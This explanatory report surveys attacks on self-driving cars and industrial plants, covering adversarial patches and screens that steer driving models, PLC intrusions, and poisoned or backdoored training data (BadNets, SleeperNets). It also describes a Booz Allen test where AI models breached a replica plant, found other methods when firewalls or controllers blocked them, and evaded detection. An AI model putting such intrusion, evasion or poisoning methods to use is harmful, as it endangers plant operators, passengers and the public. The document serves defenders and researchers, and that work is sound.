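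Each combination got three runs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which makes this a system-level test of sign recognition. The car displayed unmodified signs every time.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both types of sign. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when patterns made for one academic model were used against another.

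The published rates didn't even rank the attacks correctly. RP2 had the lowest rate in the original papers, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, and its inventors had also used it to fool an unnamed commercial car, but it failed here. A security team therefore can't use a paper's rate to predict whether an attack will work on its own car.

Two limits of the test make the cars look harder to fool. An attack that works 30% of the time will still fail three runs in a row about a third of the time. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, against less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the detectors had far more chances to find the sign than they would have in traffic. Wang and colleagues say their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five brands,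 including the decoy, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands, and none was a robotaxi.

### Why a stored sign is hard to hide

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues found that some cars store the signs they detect, a behaviour the researchers call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign's type and location until they had passed the spot.

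One successful detection is then enough for the whole approach. A hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If the moments are independent and the attack succeeds at moment $i$ with probability $p_i$, then:

$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i \qquad\qquad P(\text{appear}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)$$

Suppose there are ten such moments. An attack that hides the sign with 90% success at each moment has a $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, chance of hiding it throughout. An attack that makes a false sign appear only has to succeed once, so even with 10% success at each moment, its overall chance of working is $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

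Independence is a strong assumption. Consecutive frames show the same pattern from almost the same angle, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, hiding would work 90% of the time and appearing 10%. The rates for real cars lie somewhere between these and the rates under independence, and can only be found by testing.

Wang and colleagues applied the same reasoning to measured success rates. They photographed printed stop signs outdoors and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The last row of the table is a calculation for cars approaching at 25 to 35 mph. All figures are percentages.

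| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Whole approach | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but between 5 and 10 metres the detector finds it in nine frames out of ten. The SIB researchers' appearing attack, which makes a detector report an object that isn't there, succeeds 87.6% of the time against a known detector and 64.2% when the pattern has to transfer to other models. The tests on the four production cars covered only hiding attacks, so nobody has checked those two figures on them.

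Most of the patterns probably didn't transfer to the cars' detectors, and spatial memorisation would have defeated many that worked only part of the time. Memorisation is a weak explanation for the 28 failures on its own, because the one car that didn't store signs resisted all six patterns and both successes were against a car that did store them. The manufacturers could settle this by examining the detectors' output frame by frame.

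### Tests in which the car drives itself

Showing a sign to a perception model tests only a small part of driving. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its models' outputs, so errors can build up from one cycle to the next, or the rest of the system can correct them.

Wong and colleagues put patches on the road in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested TCP, NEAT and Rails, three driving programs from its public leaderboard. They had full access to the neural networks but didn't change any of the driving code. Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three. Neither a patch of random noise nor one calculated without correcting for light and colour stopped TCP.

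Steering was much harder to attack. The patches made the networks in TCP and NEAT output the wrong direction, but the cars stayed in lane. Both programs steer towards the next satellite-positioning target on the route if the network's planned path differs too much from it. With that rule switched off, the attack on TCP succeeded. The attack on NEAT still failed, probably because of the controller that turns its planned path into steering commands. The rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The study covers only two places in one town, and none of the three programs uses lidar.

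Sun and colleagues got a very different result with an attack they call JackZebra. The attacker drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim, with a screen on the back of the car and a camera that tracks the victim's response. The screen switches between five patterns, each designed to produce a different steering angle. If the victim drifts from the path the attacker wants, the software picks the pattern that should bring it back. This control loop lets the attack correct its own errors, which a sticker can't do.

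JackZebra was meant to lead the victim vehicle to another destination while it kept driving normally. In the CARLA simulator, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, and on the same number against TCP. The success rate fell as routes got longer, to 10 of 13 against each program on routes with three junctions. Some of the failures were simulator crashes, so they aren't evidence that the victim resisted the attack.

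The team tested the attack on one route in 14 combinations of weather and light, and it led the victim car all the way in 11. Heavy rain blurred the screen in two of the failures, and in the third a low sun reflected off the screen and shifted its colours. The hijacked cars drove about as smoothly as normal ones. They broke the rules at stop signs in two cases out of five, each time by stopping behind the lead car but not again at the line.

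In a much more modest physical test, Sun and colleagues mounted a phone on a model car and drove it indoors ahead of another model car programmed to go straight. Patterns on the phone's screen turned the second car's wheels by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left and 10 to 13 degrees to the right. This shows that a screen can steer a small vehicle through a real camera. Because the second car had no route to follow, the test doesn't show that anyone can hijack a route outside a simulator.

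Wong and colleagues found TCP hard to steer by attack, but Sun and colleagues' JackZebra led it to the wrong destination. The two studies used different versions of the simulator and of TCP. Wong and colleagues also used a fixed patch to push the car out of its lane, while JackZebra mostly influenced which legal turn the car took at junctions. The results are easy to reconcile if the version that Sun and colleagues attacked lacked the satellite-positioning rule. If it had the rule, an attack that adapts can get past a safeguard that stops a fixed patch. Running JackZebra against the leaderboard version with the rule on and then off would test whether the rule stops it, and would take fairly little work.

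In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on small vehicles that follow a track using one camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. They ran each attack ten times, for 8 seconds after 5 seconds of normal driving. False lane lines from a projector shifted the steering by an average of 0.27 on the controller's scale, compared with 0.72 when the researchers overwrote the steering command. The projection barely changed the processing time or frame rate, so a monitor that tracks the computer's workload would miss it. The other attacks, which include altering camera images inside the software, require an intruder to be in the vehicle's system already. Results from a slow vehicle with one camera transfer poorly to a robotaxi, but they confirm that projected lines can affect the steering of a real vehicle.

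So far, no test with a full-size car has used the perception results to drive a vehicle. Lyu and colleagues wrapped an Audi in their camouflage and photographed it with six cameras arranged like those on a self-driving car. They attacked four models that combine the camera images into one overhead map, a design that is now common. The camouflage eliminated between 42% and 64% of the detections made with normal paint, depending on the model. The attack needed full access to only one of the models. However, the models did not use lidar, which would still measure the Audi's shape whatever its colour. An attacker would also have to recalculate the pattern for a different type of vehicle.

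*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of path-prediction models on a moving Audi Q8, without letting them steer. Small changes to the 97 numbers that describe the car and its surroundings moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres. This is evidence that the planner is sensitive to small changes in its input, but it doesn't show that a physical attack would work, because an attacker would need access to the car's software to make those changes.

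### How far the danger was overstated

News coverage overstated the danger of printed patches that hide signs. Early papers reported how often a model failed on individual frames, and the coverage treated that as how often a car would fail. Wang and colleagues found that most such patches have no effect on production cars, and their calculations suggest that even an attacker with full knowledge of the detector would often fail over a car's whole approach to the sign. Wong and colleagues add that a car can stay in its lane after its network has chosen the wrong direction.

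That argument doesn't apply to every attack. Patches that make a car stop worked against all three programs that Wong and colleagues tested, and false signs are more effective when a program stores the signs it detects. A car that stops for no reason in fast traffic can cause a collision, and a fleet that does so can block traffic across a city. Appearing attacks deserve more attention than they have had, and a team with a limited budget should test for them before it tests for hiding attacks.

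JackZebra makes the steering threat plausible again for one kind of vehicle, a car that drives mainly by camera and whose model the attacker has obtained or can closely imitate. Patterns calculated on one version of TCP also worked fairly well on two other versions, though they were tested on only four routes. It is unknown whether they would work on a commercial system that shares no code or training data with the attacker's copy, and the results of Wang and colleagues give reason to doubt it.

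A robotaxi fleet also has a simple check that the simulated victims apparently lacked. If a car's position strays from its planned route without a recorded reason, the software can stop it or alert a remote worker. The attacker would then also have to falsify the satellite signal so that it agrees with the map and motion sensors.

A vehicle's resistance to such attacks depends heavily on whether its developers keep checks that don't rely on the camera model. TCP's rule is crude, but it stopped the steering attack. A developer who replaces such rules with one large learned model may get smoother driving but lose that protection without noticing, since ordinary road tests would show only the improvement.

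### What the defences cost and how they fail

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data with the correct labels. Lyu and colleagues retrained their models on 500 camouflaged examples. Under attack, the main detector's score rose from 0.191 to 0.615, close to its 0.618 on normal paint. Another detector's score rose only from 0.285 to 0.479, against 0.721 on normal paint. These scores are for the camouflage used in training. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could fool the retrained models by calculating a new pattern against them. Adversarial training also takes longer, because the developer has to generate the attacks, and it often reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

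Patch detection looks for areas that don't resemble a natural scene and then blurs or removes them. Sun and colleagues tried a version that smooths areas with unusually sharp changes between pixels. It reduced JackZebra's success on single-junction routes from 13 out of 14 to 9 out of 14. That drop overstates the protection, because in four of the five failed attacks the victim followed at least 98% of the attacker's route before drifting off near the end. The defence takes about 11 milliseconds per frame, which fits within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 frames per second. Rebuilding each frame with an image generator is more thorough but takes about 200 milliseconds, which is too slow.

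Simple image processing can even help the attacker. Lyu and colleagues tried JPEG compression, hoping to remove the fine detail of the camouflage. They write that aggressive compression can slightly weaken the attack, but at the strongest setting the attack grew stronger, and the detector's score under attack fell from 0.191 to 0.113. Heavy blurring raised the score to 0.283, but most of the damage remained.

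Certified robustness replaces a test result with a mathematical guarantee. One method classifies an image many times, each time using only a narrow vertical band, and chooses the class with the most votes. Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, a 20-pixel band starts at each column, and an attacker's patch is at most 32 pixels wide. The patch can then touch at most $32+20-1=51$ bands. Switching all 51 votes from the right class to the same wrong one would reduce the lead by 102, so a lead of more than 102 votes guarantees that no such patch can change the result.

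The guarantee holds against any pattern, including ones not yet invented. But the method needs 224 classifications instead of one, and narrow bands contain less information, so accuracy falls. The guarantee also assumes a maximum patch size, so a slightly wider patch can break it, and a full-body wrap is far outside it. It covers only one label in one frame, not what the car does.

Sensor fusion combines cameras with lidar, radar or both, so an attacker may have to fool several sensors at once. How much this helps depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker must fool both to hide a real obstacle but only one to create a false one. If it brakes only when both agree, the reverse is true. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier work that used physical objects to mislead camera and lidar together, and work that spoofed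 lidar while staying consistent with the camera image.

A driving program that has learned to combine camera and lidar data can fail even when the lidar is untouched. Sahu and colleagues disturbed only the camera input of two such programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. They scored each program by the percentage of the route it completed, reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Blurring every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring about two frames a second still cut Transfuser's score to 36.

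Other results were erratic. Strong electromagnetic interference reduced Transfuser's score to 0.26 when applied to every frame but had no effect when applied to every fourth frame, and Interfuser sometimes scored better under attack than without one. All these results come from a single route of 1,130 metres, so only the largest effects are convincing. Interfuser generally held up better because it has a separate safety controller. Even without an attack, though, that controller made it so cautious that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

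The last common defence is to check for consistency over time, so that the car ignores an object unless it appears in several frames. In the earlier example with ten independent moments, suppose the car accepts a sign only after three detections instead of one. The attack that made a false sign appear with 10% success at each moment now works 7% of the time, down from 65%. However, the attack that hid a real sign with 90% success at each moment now works 93% of the time, up from 35%. Each extra second of waiting at 30 mph also adds 13 metres to the stopping distance. A developer might reasonably require more evidence before accepting a new speed limit than before braking for a pedestrian.

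A separate detector can check camera images for consistency without deciding which objects are real. Sahu and colleagues' detector compares images from three overlapping cameras across two consecutive moments, which takes 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples from a route it hadn't trained on. But it had trained on the same three kinds of attack, and the simulated attackers didn't know it existed. An attacker who did could try to keep the images consistent with each other, although the researchers think this would require very precise sound or radio signals. The detector raised no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, but the true rate could still be about 1 in 600, which at 20 frames per second would mean two false alarms a minute unless the team set a stricter threshold.

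## Testing networks, remote services and controllers

An attacker who gets into the network can bypass the AI's perception by sending commands directly to a brake or a valve. A car that can't be fooled by stickers or projected images may still carry out those commands.

Intruders can target commands, measurements or displays. A false command moves the machine directly. A false measurement makes the controller, or the AI above it, respond to something that isn't happening. A false display doesn't change the process, but it hides the real state of the process from the operators. The Stuxnet worm hid this information at an Iranian uranium plant. False displays matter most in an unmanned plant, where people may be able to see the process only on a screen.

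### From the office to the controller

Many intrusions into plants start on the office network, with a stolen password or an infected attachment. Office computers usually have no direct connection to a PLC, so the intruder looks for another way into the plant network, such as the server that copies production figures to the office or a supplier's remote maintenance link. The next target is the SCADA server or an engineering workstation, where engineers write the PLC's programs. The PLC already accepts commands from both, so the intruder may not have to break into the PLC itself.

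The last step, sending a command to the controller, is often easy. In Modbus, a common industrial protocol from 1979, a write command contains a device address, a register number and a new value. It has no field for a password or a signature, so a PLC can't check whether the command came from an engineer or an intruder.

If a PLC is open to the internet, an intruder can reach it without going through the office network. Help Net Security describes a group, probably linked to Iran, that has connected to exposed PLCs at American water, energy and government sites since at least March 2026. The group used the manufacturer's own configuration software and did not need to exploit a software flaw. The FBI found that the intruders had copied project files and altered the data on operators' screens.

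Attempts to change a PLC's settings are much rarer than attempts to read them. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read Modbus registers, aimed at 14,426 internet addresses. All the write attempts came from a single machine. An unexpected write command therefore deserves a much faster response than an unexpected read.

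Testing a working plant is risky because unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial equipment even when an attack fails (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). Testers can safely record traffic on the live network to learn which devices communicate, then try the attacks on spare controllers or a replica. But a replica built from the network diagram will lack any undocumented devices, such as a modem that a supplier installed years ago, so someone has to walk through the real plant and compare its cables with the diagram.

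### Booz Allen's replica plant

On 6 October 2026 the American consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton published a test of how far AI models could get along this route. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes the test site, an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a manufacturing plant. Its hundreds of office and industrial devices were arranged in layered zones, as in a working factory, and included real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm.

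The testers told the models which ranges of network addresses to work in but gave them no source code or engineering documents. The Greek outlet Infocom reports that the testers also gave general guidance, and that the models needed human approval before each exploit or physical action.

The models met all eight objectives. One model was active in the control zone just over 16 minutes after it breached the perimeter. In a separate test, a model found the robotic arm's programming interface, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protective zones and movement limits, and moved the arm.

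The SCADA test is the most useful to a defender. The model first edited the wrong version of the operators' screens, so nothing changed. It then listed the live sessions, found the version in use and filled the control room's display with its own page. It also found a gateway with open, authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. An intruder on that gateway could command the PLCs and falsify the screens at the same time. Stronger passwords on the PLCs would not have helped, because the gateway was already logged in to them.

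Firewalls, network segmentation and security software on individual computers delayed or blocked some of the models' actions and flagged others. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local-control setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. The models often found another method, and Infocom reports that they became harder to detect when they used the equipment's own protocols and existing trusted connections. They also relied heavily on default passwords, which a plant can change cheaply.

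Booz Allen chose the objectives, built the plant and sells this kind of work. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 completed security assessments of industrial systems. The company's role and commercial interest are a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though they don't make the results wrong. Repeating it is harder because the company withheld the names of the two models.

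Meeting eight objectives out of eight doesn't establish a success rate, because an objective met on the tenth try counts the same as one met on every try. Even if Booz Allen had picked the eight at random from all possible objectives and allowed one try at each, a true success rate of about 70% could still have produced this result.

The human approvals also matter because a person who vets each exploit can block a clumsy one that would crash a controller or set off an alarm. An unattended agent might therefore perform worse, and it might also do more damage. Moving a robotic arm in a controlled way is also much easier than, say, overheating a reactor whose relief valves and independent shutdown still work.

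The Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Factory Is Still Running* makes a similar point about the screens. The model found that it could make them show false values, but no operator running a real process was deceived. The altered displays that the FBI discovered at American sites are better evidence of that danger.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested AI models against a simulated office network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended.

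The British network contained no industrial equipment and the goals were different, so the two times aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference between 16 minutes and 15 hours matters at an unmanned site. If someone checks the alarms once an hour, a 16-minute intrusion has only a 27% chance of coinciding with a check, while a 15-hour intrusion spans about 15 checks. Hardening that only delays an intruder can therefore be worth paying for, as long as someone is monitoring the alarms.

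Evidence from planning exercises is weaker. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans. Sabin reports that three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while the best American open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, succeeded in 5.2%. But the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. By contrast, Booz Allen's models had to make their plans work on real equipment, and they corrected some of their own mistakes.

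### Knowing what will break

Two attacks on Israeli targets show that an attacker who reaches a controller can still fail in many ways to damage the machine. At a food producer, an intruder switched two sets of valves in a carbon dioxide refrigeration system to manual and held them open. Liquid flowed back into the compressors and wrecked them, because compressors are built to squeeze gas and liquid hardly compresses.

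Help Net Security reports that the repair took most of a week. The replacement compressors didn't match the originals, so engineers had to rework the whole system and refill it with gas. The intruder had also changed the central controller's login, which locked the operators out. Profero, which handled the response, attributes the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a group it says the Iranian state directs.

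The commands were ordinary, but they were destructive because the compressors were running. An engineer might open the same valves by hand during maintenance, so a security system that only looks for malicious software would have found nothing wrong.

ZionSiphon, the malware aimed at Israeli water plants, had a dangerous purpose but was unfinished. A bug made it delete itself before it reached its payload, the part meant to do the damage. Even without that bug, the text that the payload added to a configuration file would have altered a dose only if the plant's software read that file and acted on it. Support for Modbus and two other industrial protocols was also incomplete. Only the component that spread the malware on USB sticks worked.

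Darktrace, the security company that analysed ZionSiphon, thinks an activated version could have done real damage. That seems too strong a claim for the unfinished code, though it would be reasonable for a finished version. The refrigeration attack is a better guide for a test plan. A team should ask its process engineers which few commands would destroy each machine, then check whether anyone on the network can send them. Refrigeration is a sensible place to start because Yeni Şafak also mentions a recent French case of hackers manipulating supermarket refrigeration to spoil food and start fires.

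### Ways into a vehicle

The best-known remote attack on a car is still the 2015 Jeep demonstration. Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy* identifies the hackers as researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, who got in through the Jeep's Uconnect entertainment system. From there they could interfere with the steering, brakes and accelerator. They reprogrammed a gateway chip that connected the entertainment system to the network carrying braking commands, even though the entertainment system had no reason to command the brakes.

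The CAN bus is the network that links the small computers running a car's brakes, steering and other equipment. Every computer on the bus receives every message. Each message carries an identifier for its subject, such as the requested braking force, but nothing that proves who sent it, so an intruder who controls one computer can imitate another. Oxford Analytica's *Connected cars have a large cybersecurity risk surface* dates the design to 1983 and notes that carmakers considered an upgrade too costly.

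A robotaxi has more connections to the outside than the Jeep had. The table lists the main routes and a test for each.

| Route | What an intruder might do | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud back end | Send false trips or maps to many cars, or track them | Whether a car rejects a trip or map that conflicts with its own checks |
| Phone app | Unlock, track or redirect a car through a stolen account | Whether one customer's login can reach another customer's car |
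| Update channel | Replace the driving software | Whether a car rejects altered, unsigned and outdated software |
| Remote assistance | Give false advice, or leave cars without help | Whether a car rejects unsafe advice and stops safely if nobody answers |
| In-vehicle network | Send steering or braking commands | Whether the entertainment system can send a message that the brakes accept |

Publicly known break-ins through the cloud have mostly exposed data. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) cites a 2022 case in which researchers used poorly secured APIs, which let programs exchange data, to enter several manufacturers' internal systems and retrieve location histories from thousands of vehicles. In December 2024, researchers revealed that anyone who found a set of unprotected cloud credentials could have read location data for around 800,000 Volkswagen Group vehicles, according to New Atlas'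 *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*.

The Ukrainian outlet Focus reports that researchers at Fortify Labs broke into the system of a BYD Shark 6, read its location and call data, and showed that they could control its headlights and wipers remotely. Switching off the headlights on an unlit road could cause a crash, but this gives an attacker much less control than steering the car would.

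### What 413 vulnerabilities do and don't count

Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at two Swedish universities studied 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024 (*Software Quality Journal*, September 2026). External applications, which include phone apps, websites and cloud services, accounted for 36.2% of the vulnerabilities, chips and embedded software for 23.5%, and telematics, the systems that record and transmit a car's data, for 14.8% (Öz, 2026, *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected*).

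The external share was nearly three times as large as in earlier research. About 45% of the flaws were rated high severity and 16% critical, compared with 5% critical in an earlier study. Many were ordinary web flaws such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form on a website.

A share can grow because everything else shrinks. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) uses a slightly different selection but includes the yearly counts, which help to show whether a share grew for this reason or because its own count rose.

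| Reported flaws | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External applications | 9 | 3 | 11 | 41 | 77 | 53 | 38 |
| Chips and embedded software | 134 | 334 | 226 | 209 | 95 | 22 | 1 |

Reports about external applications rose from an average of 16 a year in 2018–2021 to about 61 a year afterwards. The shift looks larger as a share because chip reports collapsed. The 2019 peak came from many reports about Qualcomm chips. The count depends on who is looking and what they choose to publish, so a fall from 334 chip reports to one doesn't show that chips became safe.

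The 2025 paper's external category is also broad. It covers software for parking, car rental, dealerships and insurance, so an attacker who exploited some of these flaws might still need many more steps to reach a car's brakes. Only 17 automotive flaws from the study period appeared in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Basu told Öz that the study can't establish what share of cars someone could hack.

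The figures give a robotaxi operator good reason to test apps and cloud services early, since attackers can reach them from anywhere, but they don't justify neglecting the car. Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* points out that a secure login can't replace limits inside the vehicle, and that those limits can't protect data held in the cloud.

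### One service, thousands of cars

A robotaxi company runs its cars through shared services for trips, maps, updates and remote help. Suppose it has 4,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that somebody hacks it separately from the others. The company would lose control of one car every two and a half years on average, and the chance of losing them all on the same day would be practically zero.

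Suppose instead that one service can command every car, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that somebody takes it over. The expected number of compromised cars rises from 0.4 to 4 a year, but the more important change is that all 4,000 cars would fail together. If they all stopped in traffic while 70 remote assistants were on duty, each assistant would have about 57 cars to handle.

An attacker could cause trouble without sending a false command, just by shutting a service down. Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance an average of about 73 times an hour in the third quarter, so an hour-long outage of the assistance service could leave dozens of cars waiting in the road for an answer.

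A flaw in shared software can affect several manufacturers. Basu and her colleagues scanned 20 open-source automotive projects and found 827 vulnerable libraries (ready-made pieces of code), and several projects shared some of them. Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025) also warns that an over-the-air update can carry compromised software to many vehicles at once.

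Operators can limit how many cars a single breach affects by giving each city its own back end and login keys, capping how many cars one account can command in a minute, and sending an update to 40 cars before sending it to 4,000. These limits help only if an intruder who controls the main service can't switch them off. The most dependable limits are built into the car. For example, the car's own software can block installations while the car is moving, even if the command comes from a hijacked server.

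### Defences, and why old equipment resists them

Segmentation divides a network into zones and allows only the connections that the work requires. An undivided network of 200 devices has 19,900 pairs that can communicate. Dividing it into ten separate zones of 20 devices reduces that to 1,900. Any connections allowed between zones need the most testing, because one gateway with too many permissions can undo the benefit, as Booz Allen's gateway did.

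In an old plant, nobody may know which network connections the plant needs. A recipe server might contact a PLC only during the annual cleaning, and a firewall rule based on a month of recorded traffic would block that connection. Engineers often have to run a rule in a mode that only reports violations before they let it block anything.

One-way data transfer is a stricter form of segmentation. A data diode enforces it with a light transmitter on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the office side. Readings can therefore leave the plant, but an intruder in the office can't send commands in through that link.

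A data diode also blocks an AI optimiser outside the plant from sending setpoints. The company then has to move the optimiser into the plant, have a person enter its recommendations or give up the one-way link. File transfers also need extra software, because most protocols expect a reply to confirm that data has arrived. A robotaxi can't use this defence for its main connection, since it needs to receive trips and updates.

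Authenticated commands carry proof that they came from a device with the right secret key. The sender computes a short tag:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(m, c)$$

The sender attaches a tag, $\mathrm{MAC}_K(m, c)$, to each message, where $m$ is the command, $c$ is a counter that increases with every message, and $K$ is a key that the sender and receiver share. The function $\mathrm{MAC}$ (message authentication code) gives a different tag if anyone changes the command or the counter. The receiver computes the tag too and rejects the message if the two tags don't match. It also rejects any counter value it has already seen, so an intruder can't record a genuine "open valve" command and replay it later.

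Older networks have little room for message authentication. A standard CAN message holds at most 8 bytes of data, and a 3-byte tag plus one byte of the message counter would use half of them. The tag has about 16.8 million possible values, so an intruder who guessed 100 times a second would need about 47 hours on average to get one command accepted. A receiver that raised an alarm after ten bad tags would detect the guessing almost immediately.

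Old PLCs are harder to secure because basic Modbus has no field for the authentication tag, and the processor may be too slow to compute one within the control loop's deadline. Engineers also have to install keys in every device and replace them safely, and a mistake could make a PLC reject genuine commands. A plant can instead put a small filter in front of each PLC to check commands. But the filter adds delay and can itself fail, so the emergency stop needs its own wiring.

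Authentication verifies where a command came from but doesn't check whether it is safe. An intruder who takes over a SCADA gateway or a car's planning computer can therefore send dangerous commands with valid authentication tags.

When a motor's selector switch is set to local, the motor ignores start commands from the network, which stopped one of Booz Allen's runs. This protection doesn't depend on cryptographic keys or passwords. Many PLCs have a similar key switch that blocks changes to the program while it is in the "run" position, but it works only if people turn it back to "run" after programming. The attackers behind the Triton malware could reprogram a Saudi plant's safety controllers partly because somebody had left a key switch in the programming position.

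These switches are poorly suited to unmanned sites because someone must travel there to turn the key for every program change. Managers will be tempted to leave the switch in the position that allows remote work. The trip seems well worth making for safety controllers, whose programs rarely change. If a machine's settings change every hour, it is better to allow remote changes only within fixed limits.

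Signing protects software updates from tampering on their way to a car or controller. The manufacturer signs each release with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key before installing anything. Changing a single byte makes the check fail. The device should also refuse old releases, because they can have valid signatures and still contain flaws that people have since found.

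An intruder who gets into the manufacturer's build system can get malicious software signed with a valid signature. Requiring a second signature, made with a key that the build system can't reach, helps only if the people holding that key inspect the release before they sign. Many older PLCs check no signature at all and run whatever program an engineering workstation sends them, so the workstation itself needs to be protected.

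UN rules require carmakers to have systems for managing cybersecurity and updates. David Brumley, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and runs the security company Mayhem, told Help Net Security that manufacturers treat the cybersecurity rule as a report to write. He said Audi was still shipping cars with known software flaws in 2024. Brumley sells security testing, but anyone with a copy of the software from one of those Audis can check his claim about them by comparing the software's components with public lists of flaws. Checking the signature on an update wouldn't reveal those flaws, because the manufacturer signs everything in the release, including any flawed components.

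## Checking the model, its data and the instructions it reads

A correctly signed update can still contain a model that learned something harmful before release. An attacker can corrupt the controller by falsifying the data it learns from, planting a backdoor in a model or an update, or hiding instructions in something a language-capable model reads. The harmful commands then come from the genuine controller, so checks on networks and logins do not detect them.

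### Poisoned training data and sensor history

Poisoning means altering the data that a model learns from. For *BadNets* (2017), researchers added a mark about the size of a sticky note to pictures of traffic signs and labeled the marked stop signs "speed limit". The trained models then mistook more than 90% of marked stop signs for speed limit signs. Testing the models on unmarked signs would not reveal the problem, because they had learned to link the wrong answer to the mark.

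In a plant, the training data is often the archive of past sensor readings. For example, the optimiser on a chlorine dosing line might learn from the archive that each litre of solution per hour raises the chlorine level by 0.10 milligrams per litre. If someone with access to the archive lowers every stored chlorine reading by 10%, the optimiser will learn 0.09 instead at the next retraining. To reach a target of 1.0 milligrams per litre, it will then dose 11.1 litres an hour instead of 10, and the real level will rise to 1.11.

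The PLC will correct this error if it adjusts the pump using a live analyser that the attacker can't reach, but the overdose continues if the optimiser sets the pump speed directly. An engineer who notices the new figure may accept it, because a weaker batch of solution would have the same effect.

Some controllers learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, for good results. An attacker who can edit the training records can attach high rewards to a harmful action whenever a chosen signal is present. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes such backdoor attacks on controllers for simulated tasks, including car racing and merging onto a highway. A process controller that learns the same way has the same weakness in principle, but success rates from simulated driving don't show how well the attack would work on a reactor.

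### fast16 and the falsified simulations

Engineers often train such controllers in simulators, so an attacker could corrupt a controller by falsifying the simulator's results. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a precedent, a sabotage framework with components dating from 2005. The framework made engineering programs produce wrong numbers by altering their code as Windows read them from disk, without touching any machinery.

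Symantec's *Fast16* identifies two of the targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate car crashes and explosions. The main tampering routines acted only in simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19 and reaches 30 only under the compression of a nuclear implosion. One routine gradually reduced the calculated stress from 100% of its true value at a density of 30 to 1% at 60. If the scaling is linear, the result at a density of 33 is about 90% of the true value, which an engineer could mistake for a weakness in the design.

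A car-crash simulation on the same computer would have given correct results, so an ordinary test of the software would have found nothing. The malware also copied itself to other computers on the network, so repeating the calculation on one of them would probably have produced the same error. SentinelLABS notes that checking the calculation on a separate system would have exposed the error.

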